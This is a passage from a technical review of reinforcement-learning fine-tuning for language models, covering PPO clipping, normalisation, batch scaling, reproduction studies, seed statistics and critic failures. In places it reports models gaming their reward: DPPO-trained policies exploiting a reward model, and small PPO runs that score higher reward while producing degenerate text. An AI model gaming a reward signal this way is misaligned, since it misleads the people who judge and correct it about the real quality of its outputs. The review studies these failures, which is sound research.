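A higher learning rate, more updates per batch and a wider clip range all let the policy move further from the version that generated the text. A run can therefore stay stable with a high value for one of these settings if the others are low, and a value that is safe in one recipe may be unsafe in another.

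### Rare and common tokens under the clip

The ratio that PPO clips is a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed. Changing the clip range can't solve this problem, which Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*.

Suppose the old policy gave a rare token a probability of 0.0001 and the token has a positive advantage. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability rises above 0.00012. A common token with an old probability of 0.99 and a negative advantage keeps contributing to the gradient until its probability falls below 0.792. The permitted change is 0.00002 for the rare token and 0.198 for the common one, almost 10,000 times as much.

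In Qi and colleagues' example, the rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. This gives a ratio of 100, far beyond the limit, although the policy would still choose the token only 1 per cent of the time. The common token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81, which is within the limit, but the chance that the policy chooses a different token rises from 1 to 20 per cent. In a long answer, a few changes like that can alter all the text that follows.

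Their alternative, DPPO, keeps PPO's rule that only movement away from the old policy can be blocked, but it measures the change in probability directly. It ignores a token if the update is pushing it further away and

$$\big|\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)\big| > \delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.15$, the rare token's change of 0.0099 is allowed and the common token's change of 0.19 is not.

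To find out which updates cause collapse, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least sometimes. A stable method should eventually get nearly all of them right. Methods with no limit on policy movement collapsed even at the usual low learning rates, while DPPO got close to a perfect score. The researchers then modified one of the unstable methods to block only updates that lowered the probability of a token in a worse-than-average answer by at least 0.5. This stabilised training, but a threshold of 0.8 did not. The harmful updates made up at most 0.5 per cent of the total.

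In a separate test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, removing the clip for rare tokens (those with a probability below 0.1) made learning faster. Removing only the upper limit helped little, and removing only the lower one sped up learning at first but led to a collapse in entropy. Removing both worked best. The tokens clipped most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which can change the direction of a solution.

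In five larger experiments with verifiable rewards, DPPO did better than GRPO with a raised upper clip limit, and GRPO collapsed in one of the five. GRPO's results also varied noticeably with the upper limit, while DPPO did about equally well with any $\delta$ from 0.10 to 0.20. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that the clip range hardly matters. This may be because fewer tokens reached the clip in their PPO runs, which had a lower learning rate and a KL penalty available to restrain the policy.

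Qi and colleagues also tested DPPO with a reward model trained on human preferences. After 150 steps, a 4-billion-parameter model had an average reward of 51.3 with DPPO and 36.7 with GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers, its length-adjusted win rate was 80.9 per cent with DPPO, 77.1 with GRPO and 59.4 before training. By step 450, DPPO's reward had risen to 70.3, but later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval. DPPO's better limit on each update helped the policy learn faster but didn't stop it from exploiting the reward model.

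All of these experiments used group averages as the baseline instead of a critic. They are good evidence about PPO's clipping, which GRPO shares, but they don't test the rest of PPO.

### Normalisation and averaging

Many newer recipes for training with verifiable rewards conflict. GRPO normalises rewards within each group of answers, while others normalise over the whole batch or leave out the standard deviation. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared such choices in one software framework. They trained the base and aligned versions of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each step used eight answers to each of 128 mathematics problems drawn from easy, medium or hard sets of 5,000.

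Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, although the model may have little left to learn from them. If four of eight answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO doubles the differences from the mean. If seven are correct, it is 0.33, so GRPO triples them, and the one wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65. With 63 correct answers out of 64, the wrong one has an advantage of −7.9. On easy problems, where almost all answers in a group often get the same reward, leaving out the standard deviation made training more stable and more effective.

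Subtracting the group's mean but dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation was a compromise that worked well across different rewards. A group with nearly identical rewards is then no longer divided by its own tiny standard deviation.

The other choice is how to average the loss. GRPO first averages over the tokens of each answer and then over answers, so a token in a 1,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token answer. Averaging over all tokens in the batch gives every token the same weight. This helped the base models but made little difference to the aligned ones. Raising the upper clip limit did help the aligned models. Discarding answers that hit the length limit helped on tasks with short or medium-length solutions but did little for very long ones.

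*Tricks or Traps?* combines the mixed normalisation with averaging over all tokens and calls the result Lite PPO, although it has no critic. Lite PPO had higher average scores on six mathematics benchmarks than GRPO and DAPO, a GRPO variant with several more changes. The researchers conclude that most techniques depend strongly on the model, data and rewards. The aligned models improved by only about 2 per cent in the baseline experiments, which makes it hard to compare techniques on them.

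### Batch size and longer training

A short ablation can also pick the wrong winner if one setting learns quickly and another eventually reaches a higher score. Khatri, Dhillon and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separated these effects by fitting curves to training runs with verifiable rewards that used over 400,000 GPU-hours in total. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives their formula as

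$$r_C = r_0 + (A - r_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$r_C$ is the reward after computation $C$, and $r_0$ is the starting reward. $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two settings both start at a reward of 0.2 and have $B = 1$. The first has a ceiling of 0.6 and gets halfway there from its starting reward after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.7 but takes 4,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. After 1,000 GPU-hours, their rewards are 0.40 and 0.30, so a short test favours the first. After 16,000, their rewards are 0.58 and 0.60, so the second is ahead.

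According to the survey, larger batches and longer answers raise the performance ceiling but slow early progress. Khatri and colleagues used their results to design a recipe, ScaleRL, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model with it for 100,000 GPU-hours. The run stayed stable and closely followed the curve they had extrapolated from its earlier part.

*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) suggests that part of the slow start may come from leaving the learning rate unchanged. In two kinds of training, increasing the learning rate with the square root of the batch size gave nearly the same learning curves at every batch size. Larger batches also make generation more efficient. With GRPO and a retuned learning rate, they cut the time to reach a target score by up to 29 per cent, a gain that an ablation changing only the batch size could miss.

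ScaleRL also shows how much a setting's effect depends on the rest of the recipe. It uses a loss called CISPO, which weights each token's gradient by the capped ratio but never blocks it. Training with CISPO remained stable for 100,000 GPU-hours in ScaleRL, but it collapsed suddenly and completely in one of Qi and colleagues' experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model. The models, software and other settings all differed, so neither result alone establishes whether CISPO is safe.

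### JustRL and its fixed settings

He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *JustRL*, tested whether long training needs elaborate recipes. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models on mathematics with verifiable rewards, using the same fixed settings for both. They used standard GRPO with one addition, an upper clip limit raised to 1.28. The learning rate was $10^{-6}$, and there was no KL penalty or entropy bonus. Each step used eight answers to each of 256 problems, split into four updates.

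Neither run collapsed; one lasted 4,380 steps and the other 3,440. The first model's average score on nine mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.7 to 54.9 per cent, or 54.5 in He and colleagues' later version. ProRL-V2, which started from the same model and was trained in nine stages, reached 53.1 per cent with about twice as many tokens. The second model improved from 56.7 to 64.3 per cent.

Two common additions made the first model worse. With a penalty for very long answers, accuracy on the 2024 AIME levelled off at 50 per cent instead of 55. Adding a more lenient answer checker as well, to avoid marking correct solutions wrong, lowered it to 45. Entropy fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 with either version, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 in the original run, so the policy was trying fewer kinds of solution. He et al. never tested the checker without the length penalty, so its separate effect is unknown.

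The differences appeared only after about 2,000 steps. Many ablations would have stopped by then and found the length penalty harmless.

### Fragile algorithm or fragile recipe?

JustRL makes it less plausible that reinforcement learning on language models always needs many stabilising tricks. But its settings came from common practice, so it benefited from other people's failed runs. It also had no critic or reward model, two parts that can go wrong in RLHF. He et al. limit their claims to small models and mathematics, and they can't tell which part of the set-up made training stable.

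Training did collapse with a very similar recipe when Qi and colleagues used GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, with the same learning rate and almost the same clip limits. They made eight updates per batch instead of four, and their model was a mixture of experts, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. These differences may or may not explain the collapse.

Some fragility seems to come from how PPO updates the policy. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) briefly raised the learning rate while training a simulated robot. PPO collapsed and never recovered, while two algorithms of a different type, SAC and TD3, remained stable. PPO's clip also treats tokens unevenly, which is a weakness of PPO itself that GRPO inherits. The critic can't be the only cause of collapse, because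 many of the failed runs had no critic.

Techniques added to a training recipe can cause new problems. Zheng and colleagues found that some stabilising methods worked separately but conflicted when combined, and the length penalty that worked in DAPO hurt JustRL. Removing such additions may help, but training can collapse if every restraint is removed. Plain PPO collapsed without a KL penalty when optimising a reward model, and several methods that didn't limit policy movement collapsed even with verifiable rewards.

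Chance is harder to rule out in experiments with language models than with robots. Engstrom and colleagues could average at least 80 runs per result, while studies of large language models often compare only one run per setting. Ziegler and colleagues had already found that runs with identical settings could drift by quite different amounts. If one run in five collapses by chance, a single successful run with a new technique is very weak evidence that the technique prevents collapse.

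Testing every combination of settings would take too much compute. Each JustRL run took about 15 days on 32 GPUs, or 11,500 GPU-hours. Changing ten settings one at a time, with two alternatives for each, would need 21 runs and about 240,000 GPU-hours. Testing every combination of three values for ten settings would need 59,049 runs and 680 million GPU-hours, without repeating any of them. Varying related settings together, as Andrychowicz and colleagues did, is a compromise that needs fewer runs than testing every combination. For language models, the learning rate, batch size, updates per batch and clip range would be a sensible first group, because together they largely determine how far the policy moves from the one that generated its training text.

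## Attempts to reproduce published runs

Most of the evidence so far comes from people testing methods they had designed. Outsiders who want to repeat an RLHF result need the original data, every setting that matters and enough computing time for a few failed runs. Huang and colleagues give three reasons open-source developers found OpenAI's results hard to repeat: small details in the code can affect whether training is stable, general instruction-following is hard to grade, and each run takes a long time.

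### Rebuilding OpenAI's 2019 code

In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Huang and colleagues rebuilt the code behind the OpenAI experiments by Ziegler and colleagues. The original code was hard to run because it needed an outdated version of TensorFlow and worked only on a machine with eight 32 GB V100 GPUs, which only Amazon rented out, at $31.21 an hour. Some of the training texts had disappeared or become corrupted, so the team substituted similar ones.

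The new PyTorch version had nearly the same learning curves as the original on two tasks, continuing a text with a certain sentiment and continuing it descriptively. Achieving this required matching steps that papers rarely describe. In one of them, the software divides the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If the only two possible tokens have raw scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73 per cent at a temperature of 1 and 81 per cent at 0.7. PPO's log-probabilities have to come from the same distribution as the answer, so they must be calculated with the same temperature. In an informal test, leaving the temperature out of that calculation made the KL divergence rise faster than expected and worsened performance.

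The optimiser caused a bigger surprise. Adam divides a running average of the gradient, $m_t$, by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, $v_t$, plus a small constant $\varepsilon$ that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so the early values are too low and need a correction. PyTorch corrects $v_t$ before adding $\varepsilon$, while TensorFlow adds $\varepsilon$ to the uncorrected value. With everything else written the same way, the two denominators are

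$$\sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t} \;\;\text{(PyTorch)}, \qquad \sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon \;\;\text{(TensorFlow)}.$$

Here $t$ is the number of updates so far and $\beta_2$, usually 0.999, determines how slowly the average of the squared gradient changes. At the first update, $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$ is 0.032, so PyTorch's constant is effectively about 1/32 of TensorFlow's. The difference matters for weights with tiny gradients. If $\varepsilon$ and the gradient are both 0.00001, PyTorch's first step is about 16 times as large as TensorFlow's. It shrinks as training continues.

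To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues recorded the prompts, answers and rewards from OpenAI's program and used them in their own program. The table shows the state of training after two epochs.

| Measure | OpenAI's code, TensorFlow Adam | New code, PyTorch Adam | New code, TensorFlow-style Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
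| Share of ratios beyond the clip | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Approximate KL divergence from the old policy | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |

PyTorch's version of Adam moved the policy about six times as far as TensorFlow's, measured by KL divergence, and copying TensorFlow's formula removed nearly all of the difference. The two versions led to similar results for the smallest GPT-2 model, but for GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version caused spikes in KL divergence, which reached 17.5 in one run. A paper's list of settings wouldn't show the difference, because both versions are Adam with the same $\varepsilon$.

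The team did not go on to reproduce the summarisation results. A run took almost four days, with GPU utilisation of only about 30 per cent, and cost roughly 3,000 dollars. In the run they did, the reward went up, but the policy overfitted and did not show the copying behaviour that Ziegler and colleagues had described. The team called training brittle. Each further run to check whether the failure was bad luck would have cost about the same.

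### Repeating the summarisation work at three sizes

In the 2024 N+ study, Huang and colleagues returned to summarisation, this time following the later work by Stiennon and colleagues. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on machines with eight H100 GPUs, using four random seeds for each size. A seed is a number that determines the software's random choices, such as the order of the data and the tokens the policy draws. They used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for SFT, reward modelling and PPO, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good rate at each stage. A recipe that works without such a search is more convincing because nobody picked the setting that happened to do best.

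Several details that Huang and colleagues list are bookkeeping rather than reinforcement learning, but they can still ruin a PPO run. Dropout, for example, must be off so that the probability ratios start at 1. Leaving it on also makes the KL penalty unreliable, because the log-probabilities change randomly.

Another detail is the choice of padding token. Software pads the shorter texts in a batch, and the SFT loss ignores the padding tokens. Many programs pad with the end-of-text token, so the loss also ignores the genuine end tokens and the model never learns to stop. PPO would then start from a policy whose answers nearly all run to the length limit and get the fixed score of −1, which gives it almost nothing to learn from. Huang and colleagues avoid this by using a separate padding token.

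Unfinished summaries need a fixed score, here −1, because the reward model has only learned to score the end token. For one summary, its output was 0.65 at the end token but −1.83 two tokens earlier, and as low as −7.04 further back. Reading the score at the wrong position would make a good summary look bad. The fixed score also has to be low compared with ordinary scores to discourage rambling. Huang and colleagues shift the reward model's output so that human-written summaries average 0. Even so, two SFT summaries in their examples scored −3.4 and −4.0, so a weak policy might at first score better by not finishing.

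Some reproductions start the critic from the reward model, which can improve the first updates and reduce drift. The reward model's outputs are low in the middle of an answer, so the critic's are too at first, and it has to learn during training to predict the final reward from those positions. Ablations by Zheng and colleagues suggest that the critic's starting point is not crucial.

The researchers normalised the advantages, which they call whitening, and also tested whitening the rewards without shifting their mean. Whitening the rewards mainly made the summaries shorter. These summaries won less often, but there was little difference when compared at equal length.

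The reproduction largely succeeded. As judge, GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries over the human-written ones nearly 80 per cent of the time. Both larger sizes did better than the 1.3-billion-parameter model OpenAI had released. PPO also beat SFT among summaries of similar length, so length doesn't explain the whole gain.

In two of the 1-billion-parameter runs, the KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 per cent of the time. Some of the text ran whole sentences together without spaces. Yet both runs earned a higher total reward, KL penalty included, so anyone choosing a model by its reward would have chosen one of them. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalties were about 2.5 and 4.25 points, so the reward model's scores must have risen by more than enough to offset them.

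The reward model probably caused much of the problem. At this size it agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 per cent of comparisons, which is worse than chance, compared with 73 and 77 per cent at the larger sizes. PPO optimized this inaccurate reward as designed, and a KL penalty that was strong enough for the larger models did not prevent it.

### Failures in very small models

In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) investigated why PPO has a bad reputation with models of 70 to 410 million parameters. They trained five models on three text datasets, using the same settings except for LoRA adapter size, and described three failures.

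In the first case, certain combinations of software loaded the LoRA adapter from the SFT stage as frozen. The policy generated answers and the program calculated a loss, but no weights changed. Merging the old adapter into the model and attaching a new one fixed this.

The second failure was numerical. In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, some probability ratios exceeded a million within the first few updates when the software used bfloat16. Haque and colleagues correctly explain that this format loses precision when a program subtracts two similar log-probabilities, but that can't be the whole explanation. Near −10, bfloat16 represents values in steps of 0.0625, so rounding two log-probabilities that should be equal changes the probability ratio by about 6 per cent at most. A ratio of a million needs a difference of 13.8 between the log-probabilities, so errors inside the network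 or a bad update must have added the rest. Their formula also divides by the SFT model's probability instead of the old policy's, which makes it less clear which ratio overflowed. The fix included switching the whole PPO stage to 32-bit numbers.

The third failure was degenerate text. A few extreme rewards produced very large advantages, which pushed the policy towards answers with extremely low probability under the SFT model. The remedy was to normalise the rewards and clip them at three standard deviations, skip any mini-batch with an average ratio above 5, and restore the previous weights if invalid numbers appeared.

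An ablation on the smallest model compared three set-ups. With the frozen adapter, the reward did not change. With the adapter unfrozen by hand but no reference model, training failed in the first mini-batch. With all the fixes, training completed 250 steps, though the final reward was slightly below the SFT model's. Because the last set-up made several changes at once, the test doesn't show which of them were necessary.

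All fifteen fully protected runs finished. Reward rose significantly in three, fell significantly in one and did not change significantly in the other eleven. The confidence intervals come from testing each finished model on 200 prompts, so they reflect uncertainty about its performance on similar prompts, but not variation between training runs. More seeds would have been feasible, since all the experiments together took about 16 GPU-hours.

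### Same algorithm, different libraries

Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, tested whether PPO is the same across libraries. They trained agents to play 56 Atari games with five popular implementations, using the same settings and five runs per game. With three of the libraries, half of the runs beat a professional human player, compared with fewer than 15 per cent with the other two.

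Even the three good versions differed significantly in nine games. OpenAI's original code let a game run longer before restarting it, and giving all three versions the same limit removed the difference in three of the nine. The libraries also clipped gradients differently, and only one averaged them over several processes, but neither of these explained the other six differences, which remain unexplained.

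The team then repeated three experiments from a well-known study of another algorithm, DDPG, using a different library. Two of the three recommendations no longer held. If a new method in one library is compared with PPO in another, the result may therefore reflect differences between the libraries rather than the methods. These experiments used games and simulated robots, so the percentages don't carry over to language models. RLHF software has even more parts that can differ, including separate programs for generation and training whose probabilities don't quite match (discussed in a later section).

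### Audits of language-model results

A published score can also fail to reproduce because the test was unreliable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested released reasoning models, most of them trained with verifiable rewards, under the same conditions. The 2024 AIME has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. The same model's score could differ by up to 8 points between computer clusters.

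Many of the models they tested had started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 28.7 per cent on that test over ten attempts. Open-RS1's developers had reported large gains from further reinforcement learning, but their model averaged 28.9. Of these models, only DeepScaleR, with 37.0 per cent, had robust gains across the benchmarks. Reinforcement learning clearly helped models that had not already learned from reasoning examples. One such model, with 7 billion parameters, rose from 64.3 to 79.4 per cent on a larger mathematics test. Hochlehnert and colleagues did not retrain any models, so their audit casts doubt on reported gains but can't show how often the training would work.

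*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) rebuilt the training for five methods meant to make models state fewer falsehoods. Some use reinforcement learning, and others learn from a fixed set of preferences. None fully matched its published results, and on a common benchmark none significantly outperformed its starting model. Such failures don't prove the original results wrong, because a rebuilt program can differ from the original in a detail as small as Adam's $\varepsilon$.

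### How little a few stable runs prove

Suppose a recipe collapses one time in three. A single run then looks fine two times in three, and three runs in a row look fine 30 per cent of the time. In general, if each run collapses with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ runs survive is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest collapse rate that $n$ stable runs leave open at 95 per cent confidence:

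$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The last column of the table uses the cost of one JustRL run, about 11,500 GPU-hours.

| Stable runs, no collapses | Chance of this if one run in three collapses | Highest collapse rate still possible | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 95% | 11,500 |
| 3 | 30% | 63% | 34,500 |
| 5 | 13% | 45% | 57,500 |
| 10 | 2% | 26% | 115,000 |
| 29 | below 0.01% | 10% | 333,500 |

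Studies in this area commonly use three seeds, as did the test of EasyPPO, a PPO recipe described in the next section. Three stable runs are enough to rule out that a recipe nearly always fails, but not that it fails more often than it works. The N+ study used four seeds, more than most. If both of its failures were among the four 1-billion-parameter runs, the collapse rate at that size could still be anywhere from 7 to 93 per cent.

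Comparisons between recipes are just as unreliable. If an old and a new recipe each collapse in one run out of three, and each is run once, there is a 22 per cent chance that the old one will collapse and the new one won't, which a paper could easily report as a fix for the instability.

Differences in final scores have the same problem. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used SFT, without reinforcement learning, to teach a model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and for weeks they had treated such differences as real. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ nine times in ten, when scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, each version needs about

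$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. With their $\sigma$ of 4.4 points, this meant 11 runs per version for their largest effect of 6.3 points and 40 for one of 3.2. They could afford neither.

Some reinforcement learning results vary much less between runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models on programming problems with three seeds per setting and found standard deviations of at most about 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives only six runs per version to detect a one-point difference. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, trained without a critic, differed by 1.6 to 2.0 points, though much of that was probably noise in the tests.

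But three runs are also too few to measure the spread well. *PRIOR* (2026) used GRPO to train two starting versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and found standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08 points over three seeds. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation can be anywhere from half to six times an estimate from three runs, so the first version may be no more consistent than the second. A small spread among runs that worked doesn't show how often a run fails.

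Cost is the obvious reason for using so few seeds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) cites earlier research that linked the practice to expensive benchmarks. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) trained 16 combinations of model size, algorithm and search tool with PPO or GRPO, each with a single seed, and argues that agreement across all 16 compensates for the lack of repeated runs. That argument is reasonable for the large loss of safety the paper reports. The same agreement would be poor evidence of stability, because the researchers had first tuned every combination until its reward rose steadily.

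The same selection affects the literature as a whole. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training with verifiable rewards, points out that published runs are the small fraction that worked. If three teams each try a recipe once and it collapses half the time, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one has a stable run to publish.

Repeating experiments on small models takes little compute. Running ten seeds of everything Haque and colleagues trained would take about 160 GPU-hours, a tiny fraction of one JustRL run. But results from small models can be wrong for large ones. The difference between the two versions of Adam hardly mattered for the smallest GPT-2 and only became a problem in GPT-2 XL. The drift in the N+ study affected the 1-billion-parameter model but apparently not the larger ones.

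## Experiments on why the critic fails

A bad critic harms the policy through the advantages, and the type of harm depends on GAE's $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's errors only make each update noisier. The critic makes each prediction before the policy chooses the token, so its errors don't favour one choice over another on average. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the advantage also includes the critic's predictions at later tokens, which depend on the choice. Errors in those predictions can bias the update, however many answers the policy trains on. Research in 2025 traced PPO's collapse on long answers mostly to errors that bias the update, while most of the 2026 experiments used $\lambda = 1$ and dealt with noise. Nearly all of this work used verifiable rewards.

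### Starting the critic from a reward model

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. They kept two practices from RLHF, starting the critic as a copy of a reward model and setting $\lambda$ to 0.95. An automatic checker gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Accuracy fell as soon as training began, and answers became much shorter. Length did not affect the checker's score, so the cause had to lie in the advantages. The researchers plotted the advantages by token position and found that they were most positive near the start of an answer.

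The critic failed because the reward model gives unfinished answers low scores, which tend to be lower the more of the answer is missing. A critic that starts from the reward model's weights therefore rates an answer higher as it gets longer, whether or not the answer is good so far.

Suppose such a critic predicts −3 early in an answer and −1 near the end, and the answer is wrong and gets a reward of −1. At $\lambda = 1$, the early tokens have an advantage of 2 and the last tokens have an advantage of 0, so the update makes the opening of a wrong answer more likely. If the software then normalises the advantages, those of the late tokens become negative and the update makes these tokens less likely, which would discourage long reasoning. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the effect has the same sign but is smaller, because only the rise in the critic's predictions over the next few dozen tokens counts.

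The remedy is to train the critic before the policy. Yuan and colleagues froze the policy, had it generate answers and trained the critic to predict their rewards. The critic's loss fell quickly at first, as its predictions moved into the right range, and then slowly, which they interpret as the critic learning which tokens matter. When the critic was trained this way first, answers no longer became shorter. Training the critic for 100 steps worked best. After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy on AIME problems was 20.6 per cent with 50 steps of critic training, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect overfitting at 150 steps, though a five-point gap between single runs could also be chance.

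### The fading reward

The second habit affects what the critic learns from. When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, GAE gives the critic this target at token $t$:

$$\hat{G}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}\,V_{\text{old}}(s_{t+l}) \;+\; \lambda^{T-t}R.$$

The critic's training target is a weighted average of its own later predictions and the actual reward $R$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the reward's weight is about 0.5 at 14 tokens before the end, 0.006 at 100 tokens, and $5 \times 10^{-23}$ at 1,000 tokens. For most of a long answer, the critic is therefore trained almost entirely on its own predictions. Correct predictions can still spread backwards from the end, but only over many updates, and errors spread the same way.

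Yuan and colleagues therefore used two values of $\lambda$. They set $\lambda = 1$ for the critic, so its target at every token is the final reward, and kept $\lambda$ below 1 for the policy to reduce noise. They argue that this mixture adds no bias to the policy's update, but their derivation removes only the baseline. The critic's predictions for later tokens remain in the advantage, so the policy's update still depends on their accuracy.

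The table shows AIME accuracy from the ablations, with answers of up to about 8,000 tokens.

| Critic trained first | $\lambda$ for the critic | $\lambda$ for the policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| Yes | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| Yes | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| Yes | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| Yes | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |
| GRPO, no critic | – | – | 35.8 |

The paper also lists an ablation without separate lambdas, but its AIME and general science scores are identical to those of the run with $\lambda = 1$ for both networks, so it was probably the same run. If so, the ablation shows that the policy benefits from a $\lambda$ slightly below 1. It doesn't test the fading reward, which would need a run that trained the critic first and then kept the critic's $\lambda$ at 0.95.

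*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up also from ByteDance, comes closer. It combined both remedies with five further changes and removed them one at a time. The scores are for the 2024 AIME, again with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without training the critic first | 11 |
| VAPO without separate lambdas | 33 |
| VAPO without adjusting $\lambda$ to answer length | 45 |
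| VAPO without the raised upper clip limit | 46 |
| VAPO without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| VAPO without several answers per prompt | 55 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

Yue and colleagues attribute the 27-point loss from removing the separate lambdas to the fading reward. Without the initial critic training, the policy collapsed much as it did under plain PPO. The losses from removing each of the seven changes add up to 123 points, more than twice the total gain of 55, so the effects of the changes depend on one another and none accounts for a fixed share of the gain.

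VAPO adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $\ell$ of each answer:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,\ell}.$$

This gives 0.8 for an answer of 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. Each advantage then depends mainly on roughly the next twentieth of the answer. For long answers, the reward's weight at the first token is about two in a billion regardless of length, which is far more than before but still negligible. The policy therefore depends on the critic for the early part of every answer, which may be why preparing the critic mattered so much.

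On the same base model, training without a critic had reached 47 points with DeepSeek's use of GRPO and 50 with DAPO. Part of VAPO's lead comes from imitating correct answers directly rather than from a better critic, since it scored 54 without the imitation. Three repeated VAPO runs all peaked at 60 to 61, and none crashed.

### Predictions that miss the turning points

A critic trained at $\lambda = 1$ has an unbiased target, but the target is the same at every token of an answer. If the answer ends up correct, the target is 1 even at tokens the policy wrote before it found a workable approach. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can still learn where in an answer success became more or less likely.

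The researchers took 64 answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with PPO on mathematics. They cut each answer off at 19 points and had the policy finish it 128 to 256 times from each point. The share of correct endings closely estimates the true value at that point. This share often jumped within an answer, while the critic's predictions hardly moved and sometimes moved the other way. The researchers call this value flattening. They also found it in FrozenLake, a maze game with holes to avoid, where the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate as the maze got larger and the training stayed the same.

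They propose two causes. One follows from splitting the critic's loss on a single answer into two parts, where $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average prediction:

$$\operatorname{mean}_t\big[(R-v_t)^2\big] = (R-\bar v)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_t(v_t).$$

The last term is the variance of the predictions over the answer's tokens, so the loss penalises any change in the prediction within an answer. Suppose a correct answer has four tokens and the critic predicts 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The loss is $0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34$. Predicting 0.5 throughout gives a lower loss, 0.25, although it misses the point where the answer became likely to be correct.

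The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because it stops being a disadvantage when errors are averaged over many answers. Suppose half of all answers reach the key step at the midpoint and are then correct 80 per cent of the time, while the others are correct 20 per cent of the time. Predicting 0.5 throughout gives an average squared error of 0.25. Predicting 0.5 in the first half and then 0.8 or 0.2, depending on whether the answer reached the key step, lowers it to 0.205. With enough data, the critic should therefore learn to change its prediction at the midpoint. The penalty can only slow this learning, which matters because the policy rarely writes the same half-finished solution twice.

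The other proposed cause is that the critic's training inputs are repetitive. Two neighbouring positions in an answer share all their text except for one token, so the critic represents them almost identically and their gradients point in nearly the same direction. Thousands of these gradients from one answer push the critic's predictions up or down together.

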